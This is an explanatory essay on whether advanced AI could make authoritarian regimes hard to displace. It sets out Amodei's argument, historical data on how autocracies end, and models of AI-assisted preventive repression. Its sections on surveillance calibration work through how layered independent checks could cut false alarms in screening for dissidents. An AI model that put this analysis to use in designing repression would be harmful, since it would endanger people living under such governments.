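# Could AI make authoritarian states hard to displace, and do the first rules for AI matter?

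## What is the worry, and what do its terms mean?

Voters cannot remove an authoritarian government, but such governments have often fallen through coups, uprisings, lost wars or splits among the people at the top. Some people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) fear that the technology could prevent many of these outcomes, so that an authoritarian government in power when advanced AI arrives would last far longer than its predecessors. A related fear is that the terms states agree on with one another for AI in its first years may be hard to change later. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the two fears together in early 2026.

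Amodei stated this worry most plainly in a February interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why the United States and China should not both have a "country of geniuses in a data center", Amodei's phrase for AI that outdoes the best human experts and runs in millions of copies. Amodei answered that if each side believed its own AI would win a fight, a fight would become more likely. He also worried about the people living under authoritarian governments, and feared a world "carved up into two pieces", one of them authoritarian or totalitarian "in a way that's very difficult to displace". He accepted that governments of all kinds will get powerful AI eventually. But he said "the initial conditions matter" because states will at some point have to agree on "rules of the road", and he wants democracies to have more leverage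 when that happens. Leverage is what one side in a negotiation can give, withhold or threaten.

### The argument as six premises

Written out, the argument has six premises, and a reader can accept some of them while rejecting others.

1. AI could remove what makes autocracies fall. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people often have limits to how inhumane they will be. AI-enabled autocracies would have no such limits, wrote Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He added that an AI reading billions of conversations could find pockets of disloyalty and stamp them out before they grew. Political scientists would file this under preventive repression, meaning action against opponents before they organise, as distinct from crushing open protest.
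2. A balance between AI powers would not free the people inside such a state. Several powers might each have strong AI, with none able to overpower the rest, and each could still repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI for its defence. Amodei's comparison is with the rival blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
3. Terms settled early tend to last. The terms in question include treaties, laws, technical standards and shared norms about how states build and use AI, and making them is rule-setting.
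4. Those terms reflect who is strong at the time.
5. Terms shaped by democracies would be better than terms shaped by autocracies.
6. Democracies can gain the stronger hand without overthrowing anyone, chiefly by staying ahead in AI and by making their side attractive to join.

Amodei spends pages explaining how AI could aid repression, through drones, surveillance, propaganda and an AI strategist he nicknames a "virtual Bismarck". He offers little support for the claim that early terms last beyond the remark about initial conditions. The closest support for it in the January essay is the possibility of a runaway lead, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next and whoever is ahead becomes hard to catch. That is a stronger reason to expect an advantage in capability to last than to expect a treaty to last, since states sometimes abandon agreements when the balance of power hasn't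 changed, and sometimes keep them long after it has.

Patel doubted that there would be a moment for setting terms. Three years earlier, he said, he had built his questions around a decisive moment two or three years away, but AI had instead kept improving and spreading. He suggested that everyone might just keep getting more of it. Amodei replied that progress may be smooth and still include points that matter, such as a level of skill at which one side can break into every computer system that lacks an equivalent defence. He did not know whether to expect a single critical moment, a few, or a longer window, but he expected one country or coalition to reach such a point first and some negotiation, "implicit or explicit", to follow.

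There is also a gap between the premises about life inside an autocracy and those about rules between states. Even if democracies get the terms they want, an authoritarian government could sign a limit on autonomous weapons and go on reading its citizens' messages. In the January essay, Amodei proposes an international taboo under which some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda would count as crimes against humanity. He does not explain how anyone would enforce it against a government that already has the tools. Patel gives the example of a North Korea whose AI is much worse than everybody else's but might still be good enough to keep the government in power. If so, a democratic lead in AI would do little for North Koreans, even though it would protect the democracies.

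Two of the premises have drawn objections that do not depend on any forecast about negotiations. On the first, GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* reports that Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, shares the fear that AI will strengthen autocrats' hold on power, but thinks China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control the technology. If a ruler cannot reliably control AI, it is a poor replacement for loyal police.

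The premise that democracies would write better terms draws more anger. In the magazine Current Affairs, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* calls Amodei's picture of good democracies stopping bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and argues that being authoritarian is an internal characteristic of a country and does not make it a threat to others. That point is fair, but the worry here is largely about the people living under authoritarian rule, so the objection bears more on what outsiders are entitled to do than on whether those people are in trouble. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, complains that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that Amodei's talk of democratic governance is hard to reconcile with it.

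Amodei's January list of actors to worry about puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies that are competitive in AI second. He worries about democracies because AI tools need so few operators that a government could get round the safeguards that keep its army and intelligence services from turning on its own citizens, and he notes that some of those safeguards are already eroding. His argument therefore assumes only that terms shaped by flawed democracies would still be better than the alternative.

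### What Amodei endorses and what he only explores

In the January essay, Amodei writes that one could go further than the six premises and hold "an even stronger version" of his position, in which autocracy is "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists. He compares autocracy with feudalism, which he says became unworkable with the industrial revolution.

Patel read the sentence back to Amodei and said it seemed to imply that the Chinese Communist Party could not go on existing, and that the leading country would get to decide which kinds of government the world allows. Amodei answered that he "wasn't necessarily endorsing that view". He then described an interventionist position that the essay's sentence does not spell out. On this view, an authoritarian government with AI keeps strengthening its hold until hardly anything can dislodge it, so the answer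 is to "get rid of them from the beginning". He also gave the case against it, saying that governments that expected to be overthrown would act now, in ways that could destabilise the world, and that overthrowing them all might be impossible. Still, he said the position "may end up being the right view", or may be too extreme.

His own position is narrower. He thinks authoritarianism may become more serious in the age of advanced AI than it is today, when most Western governments disapprove of it but don't react as they would to genocide. In his view, democracies should limit the power of authoritarian governments. They should not sell those governments chips or data centres (the hardware for training and running AI, known as compute), though he would let them buy cures for diseases. He also thinks democracies should bargain from strength when the rules are set, but he said explicitly that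 he was not advocating that the leading side announce that it is in charge.

The line between this and intervention is less clear than it sounds in the interview. In the January essay, Amodei gives high priority to helping democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". That falls short of a commitment to overthrow any government, but a targeted government might not see the difference, and Amodei does not say at what point degrading a regime becomes bringing it down.

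Amodei also has hopes that conflict with his first premise. AI might make dictatorship so much worse that people stop tolerating it. Engineers might also be able to build AI that gives everyone under an authoritarian government a personal model to defend them from surveillance, which the government could not suppress without falling. He offered this idea only as worth trying, recalling that people once expected social media and the internet to dissolve authoritarian power and that they did not. Patel was unconvinced by the feudalism comparison in particular, since a technology that makes old forms of government obsolete could as easily make democracy obsolete. Amodei agreed that it "could go either way".

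In November 2026 he returned to the question of legitimate rule. Responding to a report that some Anthropic staff favoured handing certain decisions to superintelligent AI, he wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He added that the argument against autocracy applies equally to government by AI (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Rejects AI Governance for Human Control*). He was not discussing foreign intervention, but anyone who takes self-determination that seriously will find it awkward to impose a government on another country in the name of security.

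### Where the argument came from, and who gains from it

Amodei made an earlier and more confident version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He wrote that democracies need "to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world, partly to avoid being overpowered by autocracies and partly to prevent abuses inside autocracies. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, grow quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would then threaten them with its military superiority and offer them a share in AI's benefits, until even its worst adversaries were better off giving up the contest. Amodei hoped this would produce an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have won. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy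 "fundamentally flawed" and contrary to the United States' own security interests.

By 2026 the language had softened from setting terms to negotiating them. Later that year, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a coalition of sovereign states that would keep admitting new members as they met its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression. Repressive regimes outside the coalition would face a bloc able to "contain and outcompete" them, which falls well short of removing them.

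Anthropic stands to gain from some of the policies it recommends. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) asks the American government to tighten export controls on chips, act against Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones, and promote American AI abroad. In the future the company prefers, Chinese AI firms, which are its rivals, do not compete for global market share outside a narrow group of autocracies. The paper also says that a lead is a prerequisite for "favorable terms with authoritarian states", so the security and business arguments support the same policies.

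None of that makes the argument wrong, and financial interests also work against it. Amodei told Patel that chip sales to China continue because so much revenue depends on them. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, reported a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". It is sensible to give Amodei's word little weight and to look for evidence from people who do not sell AI.

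### Leaders, regimes and states

How hard a government is to displace depends on whether that means removing the leader, the regime or the state. A regime is a set of rulers together with their rules for holding power. A state is the country's machinery of government, which usually outlives both leaders and regimes. When Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, the Soviet Union changed its leader, but the Communist Party went on ruling. The Iranian revolution of 1979 changed the regime, replacing a monarchy with an Islamic republic, but the state continued. In Somalia, the state itself collapsed in 1991.

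Amodei's worry is about regimes. An authoritarian regime, or autocracy, is one whose government cannot lose power through free and fair elections. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian one that also tries to control private life and belief. Regime change is the replacement of the ruling group and its rules for holding power, and it is forcible when outsiders impose it by invasion, armed attack or a sponsored coup. An AI system that kept one ruler in power until he died of natural causes would not have entrenched his regime if the regime ended at his death.

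Amodei defines "powerful AI" as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Most of the argument requires only AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at most mental work and can run in very many copies. To read everyone's messages, for example, a government needs a great many competent readers but hardly any geniuses.

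Lasting influence is also different from permanence. Path dependence is the lasting influence of early events on later outcomes; it can be strong or weak, and it can fade. Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely. Someone who says "initial conditions matter" is claiming only path dependence. Amodei makes a much bigger claim when he writes in the later essay of "potentially permanent" repression, and evidence of path dependence does not establish it.

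### How hard is "very difficult to displace"?

How hard a regime is to displace can be measured by its breakdown rate, the chance that a regime standing at the start of a year falls by the end of that year. If that chance is *p* every year, the share of regimes still standing after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*, and half have fallen after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*) years. The rates below are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

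| Breakdown rate per year | Half of regimes gone after | Still standing after 50 years | Still standing after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 17 years | 13% | 2% |
| 2% | 34 years | 36% | 13% |
| 0.4% | 173 years | 82% | 67% |

An entrenched regime is one whose yearly chance of displacement, from inside or outside, has fallen far below the historical norm for regimes of its kind. Entrenchment is therefore a matter of degree. Cutting the yearly chance to a tenth makes the typical regime last about ten times as long, but it does not make the regime permanent. Even at 0.4% a year, only about 13% of regimes would survive five centuries. A technology could halve the yearly chance of displacement, which would matter enormously to the people living under such regimes, without bringing anything like lock-in.

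Real regimes do not face the same risk every year, and their actual breakdown rates have to come from the historical record. But this simple model shows why entrenchment would be hard to recognise while it was happening. A regime has a 44% chance of surviving twenty years at a 4% annual breakdown rate, and a 92% chance at 0.4%. So if one government with AI survived for twenty years, that would only about double the odds that its rate was the lower one rather than the higher one.

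## How do authoritarian regimes end without AI?

Most authoritarian regimes end within a generation. The political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, traced the 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some point between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They count a regime as over only when the basic rules about who can lead the country change, so a handover to someone from the same inner circle does not end it.

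### How often they fall

The regimes in these data were in power for a combined 4,587 years during the period. About 226 of them fell, and 54 were still in power in 2010. That gives a rough overall breakdown rate of 4.9% a year. If that risk were constant, half of all regimes would fall within 14 years, which is also the median lifespan that Geddes and colleagues report.

The average covers large differences between types of regime. Military regimes, in which a group of officers rules and can restrain its leader, break down at about 13% a year. In personalist regimes, one man controls policy, appointments and the security services, and the regime usually ends when his rule does. The median lifespan for these two types is eight years. Monarchies and dominant-party regimes, in which a ruling party holds those powers, typically last around 23 years, which corresponds to a yearly risk of about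 3%. The rate for monarchies alone is about 2%, though this is based on only 19 of them.

Even without new technology, the yearly risk of a regime ending has varied by a factor of four or more depending on the type of regime. A one-party state that adopted AI and then faced a 3% risk each year would be no more durable than earlier one-party states.

Autocracies also seem to have become more durable before advanced AI arrived. Democracy Digest cites an estimate by Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and for nearly 25 years since. Digital surveillance spread in those years, but so did electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections and tilt them heavily in the government's favour. *Perfect Dictatorship*, a study of such regimes, notes that dictatorships' survival rates more than doubled as electoral autocracies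 multiplied.

The longer lifespans may exaggerate how far the risk has fallen. *The Digital Dictators* (Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright, 2020) counts 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, or about 2.4 a year. With 54 regimes standing in 2010, the breakdown rate was about 4% a year, which is below the postwar average but well above half of it. Lifespans may have risen more than the risk fell because fewer new autocracies were appearing, which raises the average age of those that remain. Autocracy is not dying out, however. V-Dem, a research institute that measures democracy by different criteria, counted 92 autocracies in its 2026 report, and many of them are becoming more repressive (Fortune, 2026).

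### Insiders and crowds

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik argues that every dictator has two problems: controlling the population and sharing power with the elites who help him rule.

Sharing power is hard because no court or other independent authority can hold a dictator to his promises. His allies can enforce them only by threatening to overthrow him, and they can't always tell whether he is quietly taking more than his share of power. If he gets away with this often enough, he becomes too strong for them to threaten. The problems of sharing power and controlling the population also make each other worse, since a ruler who needs soldiers to repress the population gives those soldiers the means to remove him.

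Dictators have been in more danger from insiders than from the public. Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, about two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 dictators gave way to public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Even if every uprising had failed and every ruler had ignored public pressure, about four-fifths of these dictators would still have fallen.

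This count probably understates the power of crowds, because protest often persuades insiders to act. It also covers the fall of leaders, and regimes often outlive their leaders. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies ended the regime. The gap is widest in monarchies and dominant-party regimes, where leaders fall at least about twice as often as regimes. It is narrower in military regimes, where 16% to 20% of leaders fall each year, compared with 13% of regimes. Fellow officers carry out most of those ousters, according to a review of research on military rule by Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014).

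The way authoritarian regimes end has changed since 2000. Kendall-Taylor and colleagues count 44 regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017, of which protests brought down 10 and elections 19. In the same years, 60% of dictatorships faced at least one antigovernment protest of 50 people or more. Democracy Digest now calls mass protest the most significant threat to the typical authoritarian regime. A technology that only suppressed protest would therefore protect a regime more today than it would have in 1970.

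### The ways out

A coup needs only a few people, but they have to trust one another. In January 1971 Idi Amin, Uganda's army commander, seized power while President Milton Obote was at a Commonwealth summit in Singapore. This changed the regime as well as the leader, because control passed from a party government to a different group with a different ethnic base.

An uprising involves far more people than a coup, and it usually succeeds when soldiers stop obeying orders. Romanian troops fired on protesters in December 1989. On 22 December, after the defence minister died, the army changed sides. Nicolae Ceaușescu fled by helicopter, and soldiers executed him three days later.

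Such victories have become rarer. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who has catalogued campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence since 1900, reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that about 65% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 1990s and fewer than 34% after 2010. Part of the explanation is that movements had become smaller relative to the population and relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes and other methods that put pressure on a regime's supporters. But violent campaigns also did worse, which suggests that governments had become better at defending themselves. The decline began before anyone had the kind of AI that worries Amodei.

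Rulers also leave without a fight. Brazil's generals took power in 1964, began to loosen their controls in the mid-1970s, and passed an amnesty in 1979 that covered their own torturers. They handed the presidency to a civilian in 1985. Military rulers give up power this way more often than others, partly because officers can return to the army. Some ruling parties accept defeat at the polls, as Mexico's did in 2000 after seven decades in power.

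Personalist rulers have much less reason to negotiate. After losing power, 69% of them face exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes, according to Geddes and colleagues. Some form of force ended more than 80% of personalist regimes and more than 60% of dominant-party ones.

What replaces a regime also varies with how it ends. Fewer than one in five forced breakdowns led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of unforced ones. Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other differences between the countries, so force may not be the cause. More than half of all breakdowns in their data produced another autocracy, so people do not necessarily become freer when a regime is displaced.

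Authoritarian regimes usually survive the death of a ruler. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz) examined 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014 and found that the regime survived in roughly nine cases out of ten. Insiders usually have more to lose from a struggle than from agreeing on a successor. Spain was an exception. Francisco Franco died in November 1975, and within two years the king and prime minister who inherited his system had dismantled it and held free elections. *Why Dictatorships Fall* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) found that the risk to the regime is greatest when the dead ruler had concentrated power in his own hands. If AI could keep a dictator alive for longer or solve his succession problem, it would prevent a kind of collapse that has been rare so far.

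Foreign armies have ended few authoritarian regimes, but those include some of the worst. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and killed about a quarter of the population before Vietnam invaded and drove them from the capital in January 1979. Cambodian defectors fought alongside the Vietnamese. Geddes and colleagues attribute even fewer collapses to foreign occupation, listing only three: the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. Foreign governments can also bring down a regime by withdrawing support it depends on.

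A bad economy can weaken a regime in several of these ways at once. Geddes (1999) found strong evidence in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* that regime transitions of all kinds are more likely in downturns. Adam Przeworski and his co-authors later concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships, but Geddes and colleagues point out that the Przeworski data recorded a dictatorship's fall only when democracy followed, and so missed crises that replaced one dictatorship with another.

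### Why some regimes were already hard to displace

A ruling party helps solve the problem of sharing power. It gives ambitious people a career and a reason to wait their turn, and it can make the ruler's promises to them more believable. Beatriz Magaloni, in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that regular multiparty elections can help too, by strengthening the party against the dictator. A party also keeps most of society loyal, or at least quiet, once schooling, jobs and travel depend on membership, according to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of a book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz. The three found, according to the review, that autocracies run through a dominant party last twice as long as others.

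Geddes and colleagues found that concentrating power in one man makes military-led regimes last longer but shortens the lives of party-led ones. A party leader who no longer needs his colleagues may feel safer even though his regime has become more likely to fall.

Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way found in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that regimes born in violent social revolution lasted nearly three times as long on average as other autocracies. They argue that revolutionaries make enemies by attacking powerful groups at home and abroad. Some of these regimes, including the Khmer Rouge, fall in the wars that follow. Those that survive emerge with a tightly knit elite and an army that the party built itself, which makes coups unlikely. They have also usually destroyed the landowners, churches and rival parties around which an opposition might form. China, Vietnam and Cuba fit this pattern.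 This durability tends to fade as the founding generation dies.

North Korea fits this pattern less neatly, since Soviet occupiers installed Kim Il-sung, but it has outlasted nearly all its peers. The regime dates from 1948 and has survived the end of Soviet aid, a famine in the 1990s that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people, and the deaths of two rulers. Its methods are mostly old. The state grades families by political loyalty, requires neighbours to report on one another, punishes the relatives of offenders, and sets its security agencies to watch the army and each other. Carnegie Corporation of New York describes the typical twentieth-century autocrat as a "dictator of fear", who silenced critics and blocked most movement of people and information across the border. North Korea has kept up these controls throughout, with food and fuel from China in hard times.

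That is still far from permanent. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and ranks global problems, notes that no oppressive regime has yet stayed entrenched in the same form for more than about a century. Nazi rule in Germany lasted 12 years.

East Germany had something close to mass surveillance without computers. By 1989 the Stasi, its secret police, had almost 100,000 regular employees and between 500,000 and two million informants in a country of about 16 million, according to Kendall-Taylor and colleagues. That is one informant for every 8 to 32 people. Yet when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the security forces did not shoot, and Moscow would not send troops to save the government. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi had plenty of information about its opponents, but the regime lacked people willing to act on it whatever the consequences,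 and a patron willing to step in. This is only one case, but it is a good reason to doubt that better surveillance alone would have saved other regimes.

### What AI would have to block

Closing one route leaves the risk from all the others in place, so an AI that entrenched a regime would have to deal with most of these:

- **Coups and elite splits.** Officers and officials can plot together without the ruler finding out, and they command the forces he relies on.
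- **Uprisings.** Soldiers and police may refuse to fire when the crowds are large enough.
- **Negotiated exits and lost elections.** Rulers may decide that leaving is safer than staying, or call a vote they wrongly expect to win.
- **Succession.** A ruler who has gathered power into his own hands may leave nobody able to hold the regime together.
- **Defeat or abandonment.** A stronger state may invade, or a foreign patron may stop paying.

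## Can AI detect and prevent opposition?

Coups and uprisings both depend on people finding allies before the government finds them, so a technology that stopped opponents from organising would prevent two of the main ways authoritarian regimes fall. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2020) call preventive repression an authoritarian government's first line of defence. The practice long predates computers. Joseph Fouché ran a secret police for Napoleon, and Alfredo Stroessner's regime in Paraguay was famous for "nipping in the bud" any group that might turn against it.

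### How surveillance can stop a movement before it starts

Suppose a factory worker in an autocracy wants to start an illegal union.

The government begins by collecting traces of what people say and do. Dragu and Lupu mention voice recognition on mobile networks, location tracking, reading emails and texts, and spyware that secretly turns on a phone's microphone or a laptop's camera. The worker leaves traces when he messages his colleagues, and when six colleagues' phones spend an evening in the same flat.

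Next the government has to identify him by matching a voice, face or account to a name. AI is already good at this when the state has a person on file. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) accept this in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, although they doubt most of the larger claims about AI and repression.

Prediction is harder, because the government has to work out which of its millions of discontented citizens will act. A keyword filter can find the word "strike", but a language model might also notice that several people who have never met socially plan to call in sick on the same day. Amodei is worried about this ability.

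The government can then intervene early. It could arrest the worker, have him transferred to another site, freeze his bank account or block his messages. Measures like these make it harder for a group to communicate, meet and pay for things. Chinese platforms already automate some of this work. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), WeChat, Weibo and Douyin adopted AI censorship tools when there were too many posts for human reviewers to check, and this moved censorship from deleting posts after the fact towards suppressing them in advance.

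Finally, the worker's colleagues censor themselves. They may have seen what happened to him, or only heard that the government reads everything. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates never know whether the guard is looking at them. It makes people obey a government that can't watch them. But it depends on the surveillance system's reputation, and people who see the system make obvious mistakes may stop fearing it.

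### A model of the contest

Phones and social media help the opposition too, and for years people argued about which side gained more. Dragu and Lupu's 2021 paper in *International Organization* models both effects together.

A government chooses how much effort *r* to put into preventive repression, and an opposition group chooses how much effort *p* to put into organising. *S*(*r*) is the chance that the government stops the group before it gets going. If the government fails, *G*(*p*) is the chance that the group brings it down. The government therefore falls with probability [1 − *S*(*r*)] × *G*(*p*). Effort uses up resources on both sides, and a higher level of technology, *t*, reduces the resources each side needs for an extra unit of effort.

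Each side increases its effort until the marginal benefit equals the marginal cost. For the government, this means *S*′(*r*)*G*(*p*) = marginal cost of repression, and for the opposition, *G*′(*p*)[1 − *S*(*r*)] = marginal cost of organising. When the opposition tries harder, *G*(*p*) is larger, so the government gains more from extra repression and represses more. But when the government represses harder, 1 − *S*(*r*) is smaller, so the opposition gains less from organising and does less of it.

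Better technology therefore always increases preventive repression and the chance that the government stops its opponents early. This holds even for a technology that helps only the opposition, because the government expects more trouble and represses more in response. The government would still rather ban such a technology. The opposition may put in more or less effort, since organising becomes easier but also more likely to fail.

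The chance that the government falls can also rise or fall, and Dragu and Lupu expect it not to move steadily in one direction. A simple version of their model shows why. Let *S*(*r*) = *r* and *G*(*p*) = *p*, and let the two sides' costs be *r*²/2*t* and *p*²/2*t*, so that technology helps both equally. The results below illustrate the logic and are not estimates.

| Technology level *t* | Government stops the group early | Group wins if it gets organised | Government falls |
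|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |
| 4 | 94% | 24% | 1% |

Technology makes this government less secure at first and very secure later, even though both sides get the same help throughout. Someone who read only the first two rows would conclude that the technology liberates people.

The last row assumes that prevention can approach certainty. If the government can never stop more than 80% of opposition groups, however much it spends, its chance of falling at level 4 is 16%. That is double its chance at level 2, because organising has kept getting cheaper while prevention has stopped improving. Much therefore depends on whether AI-assisted prevention has a limit, and the sceptics' main arguments are reasons to think it does.

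Dragu and Lupu's argument is theoretical, and they say that empirical studies of the internet and social media have not settled the matter. Their model also explains why the evidence is hard to interpret. Studies of how technology affects existing protest movements will miss the movements that governments prevented. If governments get better at prevention, they may also shoot and arrest fewer protesters only because there are fewer protests, which could look like progress on human rights.

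The model has one opposition group and treats the government as a single actor. It therefore leaves out the insiders who carry out most coups, some of whom may run the surveillance.

### The calibration dilemma

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that every surveillance system faces a trade-off they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A predictive system gives each person or message a score, and someone has to decide what score counts as dangerous. A low threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, which wastes the security services' time and turns harmless people into enemies. Raising it reduces these false alarms but lets more plotters go undetected. Regimes may swing between the two, tightening until the public reacts and then loosening abruptly, as Anastasopoulos and Lian think China did with its pandemic controls in 2022.

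Their strongest evidence is arithmetic showing that when real threats are rare, even an accurate system flags mostly innocent people. A system that is 99% accurate would flag 99% of real threats and clear 99% of innocent people. If it scanned a million people, ten of whom were real threats, it would probably catch all ten, but it would also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of the people it flagged would be a threat. They argue that no amount of processing power can change this.

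This is correct for a single screen, but a security service can run more than one. Suppose it runs a second check, equally accurate and independent of the first, on everyone the first one flagged. Independent means that innocent people wrongly flagged by the first check are no more likely than other innocent people to be wrongly flagged by the second.

| Independent checks failed | Innocent people still flagged | Real threats still flagged |
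|---|---|---|
| One | about 10,000 | 9.9 |
| Two | about 100 | 9.8 |
| Three | about 1 | 9.7 |

The rarity of real threats is not enough on its own to make the system fail, because each check multiplies the odds that a flagged person is a real threat by 99. The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and end near 10 to 1, though the checks miss about 3% of the real threats.

More computing can help with the second check, which people would otherwise have to do. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human review is a bottleneck because alerts pile up faster than analysts can deal with them. In a country of 1.4 billion people, a first screen like theirs would flag 14 million. Even the Stasi could not have read a year of messages from each of them. AI that reads as well as a trained analyst could, though it would cost money. Under the same assumptions, it would pass on 140,000 names to a third check,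 which would leave about 1,400 innocent people still flagged.

But the checks have to be independent, and running more models doesn't make them so. Three systems trained on the same police files will tend to make the same mistakes. A dissident's cousin phones the same people as the dissident, and a novelist writing about a coup searches for the same things as a man planning one. If one innocent person in a thousand looks guilty in all the data a government holds, about 1,000 innocent people per million will stay on the list after any number of checks of that data. Only a new kind of evidence, such as an informant's report or a search of the house, would clear them.

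Different checks can also miss the same people. Someone who leaves his phone at home and talks only outdoors may escape every digital check, and people this careful may be the most dangerous to the state. Some signals don't exist yet. A bystander who will join a crowd next month hasn't decided to do so today, so there is no plan for AI to detect.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They invent slang, switch platforms or go back to meeting in person, and a model trained on their old habits becomes less accurate. This is true, but evasion hurts the opposition as well as the state. A union that can recruit only through trusted friends will grow slowly, and if everybody evades surveillance by keeping quiet, the government has most of what it wanted.

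### Does a brutal regime mind false alarms?

The dilemma matters only if false alarms harm the government, and that depends on how it responds to them. If it imprisons everyone it flags, 10,000 mistakes per million people are a serious problem. If it only reads their messages more closely, they will never know. A government can set a low threshold for watching people and a much higher one for arresting them, which removes much of the pressure to choose between the two kinds of error.

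Some governments have also survived after wrongly treating huge numbers of people as opponents. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police worked to regional quotas and shot roughly 680,000 people. Most of them had plotted nothing, but the Soviet regime lasted another half-century.

Milder overreach may provoke little anger. PoliSciData's *Censoring the Small Stuff* summarises the work of the political scientist Tony Zirui Yang, who argues that when Chinese censors remove harmless material as well as political material, people come to see censorship as normal. It also describes another of his studies, in which more than half of respondents had reported online content, and those encouraged to report simulated posts became more supportive of the censorship apparatus. People who take part in a system of control may object to it less, and their reports give the authorities information that doesn't depend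 on prediction.

Still, even a ruler who cares nothing for his victims has reasons to want accuracy. Anastasopoulos and Lian observe that people obey partly because obedience keeps them safe, and that random punishment destroys this incentive. Falsely accusing a general is also far more dangerous for the ruler than falsely accusing a student. Stalin's purge of his officers weakened the Red Army before the German invasion. Officers who expect to be falsely accused also have a motive to strike first, which revives the threat from insiders. So false alarms constrain a brutal regime less than they would a government that needs public support, and they constrain it most in dealing with the people it depends on most.

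### When repression spoils the data

A different objection is that repression may degrade the data AI learns from. In 1998, the economist Ronald Wintrobe described a "dictator's dilemma" in which repression makes people hide their discontent, so a ruler who represses more knows less about the threats he faces. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) re-examines the idea formally. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, the political scientist Eddie Yang proposes a "digital dictator's dilemma" in which frightened people write cautious posts and AI trained on those posts performs worse.

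*Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Yang tested this on censorship. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service resembling Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had used. He found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression earlier. The loss of accuracy was larger in times of crisis, when censors most need to be accurate and people say things they have previously kept to themselves.

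Giving the model more of the same data barely helped. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts on similar subjects by Chinese-language users of Twitter, where the Chinese government did not control what people wrote. The model could now learn from the kind of talk that people on Weibo had learned to avoid. In a later version of the paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang calls the difficulty an "authoritarian data problem" and reports the same pattern.

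The Twitter result makes the dilemma less reassuring. Large language models learn from text from all over the world, much of it from countries without heavy censorship, so they start with some of the knowledge that Yang's model had to get from foreign text. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, make the related point that data from democracies are valuable to AI used for repression elsewhere. Foreign text is an imperfect substitute, since Chinese speakers abroad do not talk quite like people in Henan, but an autocracy could keep using it for as long as open societies exist.

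Yang's experiment also measured a narrower ability than the one Amodei fears, since it tested whether a model could recognise sensitive public posts. A government that reads private messages sees people when they are less guarded, although they will grow more careful once they know they are being watched. It can also repress less in some places to learn more. Millions of posts about protests and strikes circulated on Weibo between 2009 and 2013, many of them critical of the authorities.

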